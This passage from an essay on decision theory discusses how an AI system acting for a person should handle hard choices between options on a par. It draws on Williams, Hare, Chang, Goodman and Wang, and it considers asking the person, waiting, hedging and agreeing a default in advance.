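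The philosopher Adam Elga has objected to a similar rule for ordinary uncertainty because a person's opinions would change without new evidence. Williams has two replies. The first is that Alpha could keep the record only to coordinate her actions, without changing what she believes. The second is that if choosing involves making up her mind, her opinion does change. A system acting for Ana can use only the first reply, because its own past choices are not evidence of what she values.

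Under a weaker rule, the system would refuse any option that is worse, at every admissible weight, than one it has already given up. This would block the swap on Thursday without discarding any weights, so a choice about a weekend would not affect a choice about a career.

Ana could instead choose a plan for the whole week on Monday. The plan "give up the improved post, then take the original" is not best at any weight, so she would never adopt it. Weatherson's own version of Caprice judges whole sequences of choices in this way. But this works only if Ana knows on Monday what the employer will offer on Thursday. To be safe in general, she would need a plan for every situation that could arise, and Williams thinks no human being could form one.

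A computer could store a much longer plan than Ana could, but a complete plan would bring back the problem it was meant to avoid. It would have to specify the vocation score at which the system accepts a post, and any such score corresponds to a weight. Williams credits Michael Caie with the point that one can keep track of a complete plan by adopting the beliefs and utilities that would justify it. A system with a complete plan would therefore behave as if Ana had a complete preference, which the designer would have chosen arbitrarily.

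One response is to deny that the loss shows irrationality. On a time-slice view, what a person should do now depends on her situation now and not on what she chose before. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* (Moss 2015) defends such a view against Williams's, and argues that we should understand people torn between interpretations of a decision like people torn between incommensurable values. By Thursday, the improved post is no longer available to Ana. No one would object if a neighbour with the same values, who had never received the better offer, took the original post, and on a time-slice view Ana can take it too. Her two choices led to a worse result than she could have had, but neither was irrational when she made it.

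This is a good defence of a person who changes her mind, and it fits Ruth Chang's view that people can rationally change direction in life, but it does little to justify a system that makes both swaps for her. If Ana's values are just as unsettled on Thursday as on Monday, the system has given up an improvement she would certainly have wanted. If she has made up her mind and asks for the original post, the system should accept it, after reminding her that she turned down a better offer and checking whether it is still available.

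### Two opaque boxes

Caspar Hare's 2010 paper *Take the Sugar* describes a different puzzle. You don't prefer either of two prizes, but you aren't indifferent between them. Someone flips a coin to decide which prize goes into which of two opaque boxes, then adds a dollar to the box on the right.

One argument for taking the right-hand box is that each box is equally likely to contain either prize, and the right-hand box also contains an extra dollar. But there is also an argument that you have no reason to prefer it. However the coin landed, if you could see inside, you would find one prize plus a dollar in the right-hand box and the other prize in the left-hand box. A dollar is too small an improvement to make you prefer either box, so you already know that you would have no preference if you looked.

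In Ana's case, one box contains the contract for the post and the other contains everything she needs to stay. The bonus raises the main score of whichever option is in the right-hand box from 10 to 10.2.

| | Left box | Right box | Better box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before opening, at any weight | 5 on average | 5.1 on average | right |
| Opened, post on the right | 10w | 10.2(1 − w) | indeterminate |
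| Opened, staying on the right | 10(1 − w) | 10.2w | indeterminate |

Hare argues for taking the sweetened box, and Caprice gives the same answer because that box has the higher average at every admissible weight. This seems right. Someone who refuses it gives up a bonus she would value whichever prize she got, and gains nothing. So a system should not wait until it is certain that Ana would prefer the result to the alternative. If two removal firms were equally likely to be free on the day she needed one, and one offered slightly better terms for every possible move, the system should book that one even if she was still torn about where to move.

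The boxes do not help with Ana's actual decision, because she knows which option is which. A system could hide the options from her and shuffle them, but that would be the same as flipping a coin.

### Chang's proposal to hand the choice back

Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that an AI system should recognise hard choices, by which she means choices between options on a par, and involve a person when it meets one. She distinguishes these from choices where the options are uncertain, incomparable or indeterminate. She thinks the relation between the options always makes it permissible to choose arbitrarily in those cases, but never when the options are on a par.

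Chang's claim concerns only reasons that come from the comparison itself, not outside reasons such as saving time, so it does not rule out flipping a coin because a deadline is about to pass. Her contrast between parity and indeterminacy is open to dispute. Williams attributes hard choices to indeterminacy and still forbids Alpha to flip the coin, so a designer can reject coin flips without accepting parity. Wang thinks the stakes matter more. Tossing a coin seems fine for a traveller choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona but inappropriate for Sartre's student, although both choices are hard in the same way.

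Chang is leading a project to build such systems. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a recruitment system that would rank candidates as usual but flag a hard choice to the hiring committee. The committee would decide which values matter most in that case, and its decision would change how the algorithm ranks later candidates. The team is also working on an app for personal decisions, which would identify whether a choice is hard, go through the values at stake and ask the user what she is willing to commit to. The project is planned to last one year and uses simplified models.

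In a February 2025 talk, reported in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang said that a machine may be able to predict a person's commitment. But if the person never makes that commitment, the machine's values will differ from the person's. If a system correctly predicted Ana's commitment to her father and declined the post for her, she would be at home without the commitment that was supposed to make staying better. People who think that hard choices are vague can give predictions a larger role, as a way of guessing what Ana would decide when nobody can ask her.

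### Is there a hard limit on AI?

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) uses Chang's theory to draw the stronger conclusion that AI "cannot, and should not, resolve" hard choices.

1. Machine learning needs an objective function that reduces everything that matters to a single number.
2. For any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal.
3. Options on a par are neither better, worse nor equal, so no such function can represent them.
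4. AI therefore cannot resolve a choice between them.

The third step is correct, but it limits only systems that use a single number. A system that keeps a set of utility functions can represent that neither of Ana's options ranks above the other, and can then stop and ask her.

Goodman also thinks, independently of the mathematics, that people should resolve hard choices for themselves, which they do by committing to one side and so creating a reason for it. His main example is fairness in hiring. One definition requires a system to treat men and women with similar characteristics alike, and another requires it to recommend both at the same rate. These and other definitions generally conflict, so people have to commit to one before anyone can build the system. Goodman's argument is a good reason not to let a system settle Ana's values for her, but it doesn't rule out her authorising it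 to act when she is unavailable.

Wang divides the question into two problems. One, the identification problem, is that current AI agents cannot tell when options are incommensurable. An agent that adds up weighted scores always finds a winner or a tie. An agent that only discards options worse in every respect keeps too many, because it cannot even rank preventing the Holocaust above having a piece of cake. Checking whether an agent splits its probabilities evenly between options does not work either, since an even split could also mean indifference or a lack of information.

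Wang suggests building an agent from several reward models with slightly different weights and applying the same unanimity rule as for a set of utility functions, so that a choice counts as hard when the models rank the options differently. Wang has not tested the idea, and the agent's behavior would depend heavily on how far apart the weights were. With weights from 0.54 to 0.56, every model would rank staying first for Ana, and the agent would never consult her. With weights from 0 to 1, almost every choice would count as hard.

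The resolution problem is that an agent that recognises a hard choice still cannot settle it as a person can. Wang agrees with Chang that people can form a new preference by deliberating. To do the same, an agent would need the freedom to change its own objectives. But then it might not stay faithful to Ana's objectives, since the agent could settle her dilemma by ceasing to care about her father.

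### Asking, waiting and agreeing a default

If the system should not settle the matter itself, it can ask Ana. The main drawback is the demand on her attention. If she was undecided about 3% of 200 small decisions a day, the same share as in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment with gambles, the system would send her six questions a day, most of them about things that hardly matter. Some choices also have to be made too quickly for the system to ask. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice back to its driver would be useless and dangerous. Asking makes more sense for decisions that are rare, slow and important, as Ana's is.

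Waiting helps her only if she will use the time to decide. Elga put a version of this problem to Williams. Suppose the broker will pay Alpha a small bonus, worth 1, to decide in five minutes instead of now. If she expects to choose at random with even odds, waiting is worth 56 if she is Omega and −94 if she is not, so Caprice forbids it, as it does the coin flip. This looks absurd, because she would have the same options later and a little more money. Williams answers that she should expect to invest later if she is Omega and to reject if she is not. Waiting is then worth 101 or −89, which is better than deciding now in either case.

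By the same reasoning, a system should ask the employer for another month only if Ana will spend it making up her mind. If the system will just pick for her at the end, the delay achieves nothing, and the employer may give the post to someone else in the meantime.

Sometimes the system can keep both options open by giving something up, for instance by accepting the post on slightly worse terms with a right to withdraw. Caprice never permits such a sacrifice, because at each admissible weight one option is already best, and choosing it now is better than giving something up to choose it later. This seems wrong for a system that acts for someone else. Besides the indeterminacy in Ana's values, the system is uncertain about what she will decide, and the usual arguments for hedging apply to that ordinary uncertainty.

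Suppose Ana will settle on some weight in her range, with every weight equally likely. She will get 5.5 points on average if the system declines the post and she stays, and 6.3 if it lets her choose. It would therefore be worth giving up as much as 0.8 points to keep both options open, provided that points at different weights are comparable. But keeping them open can also harm other people, since an employer who holds a post for someone who then withdraws may lose the next-best candidate.

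Finally, Ana can agree on a default in advance. Wang describes how researchers simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers. One policy ranked patients by medical urgency, minus a fixed penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. The researchers could eliminate policies that were worse than another in every respect, but they left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Policymakers can make the difficult trade-off once, when they have time to think, and a computer can then use their rule to rank patients as soon as a liver becomes available.

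Ana could similarly tell the system what to do if an offer is about to lapse and it cannot reach her. Her instruction would depend on the day she gave it, because she would tell the system to accept the post if her weight was 0.4 that day and to decline if it was 0.6. The system could reduce this problem by asking her on several days, showing her any earlier answers that conflict, and asking her to renew the instruction every few months. She may still be torn when she gives it, but the decision will be hers, and she can change it before Friday.
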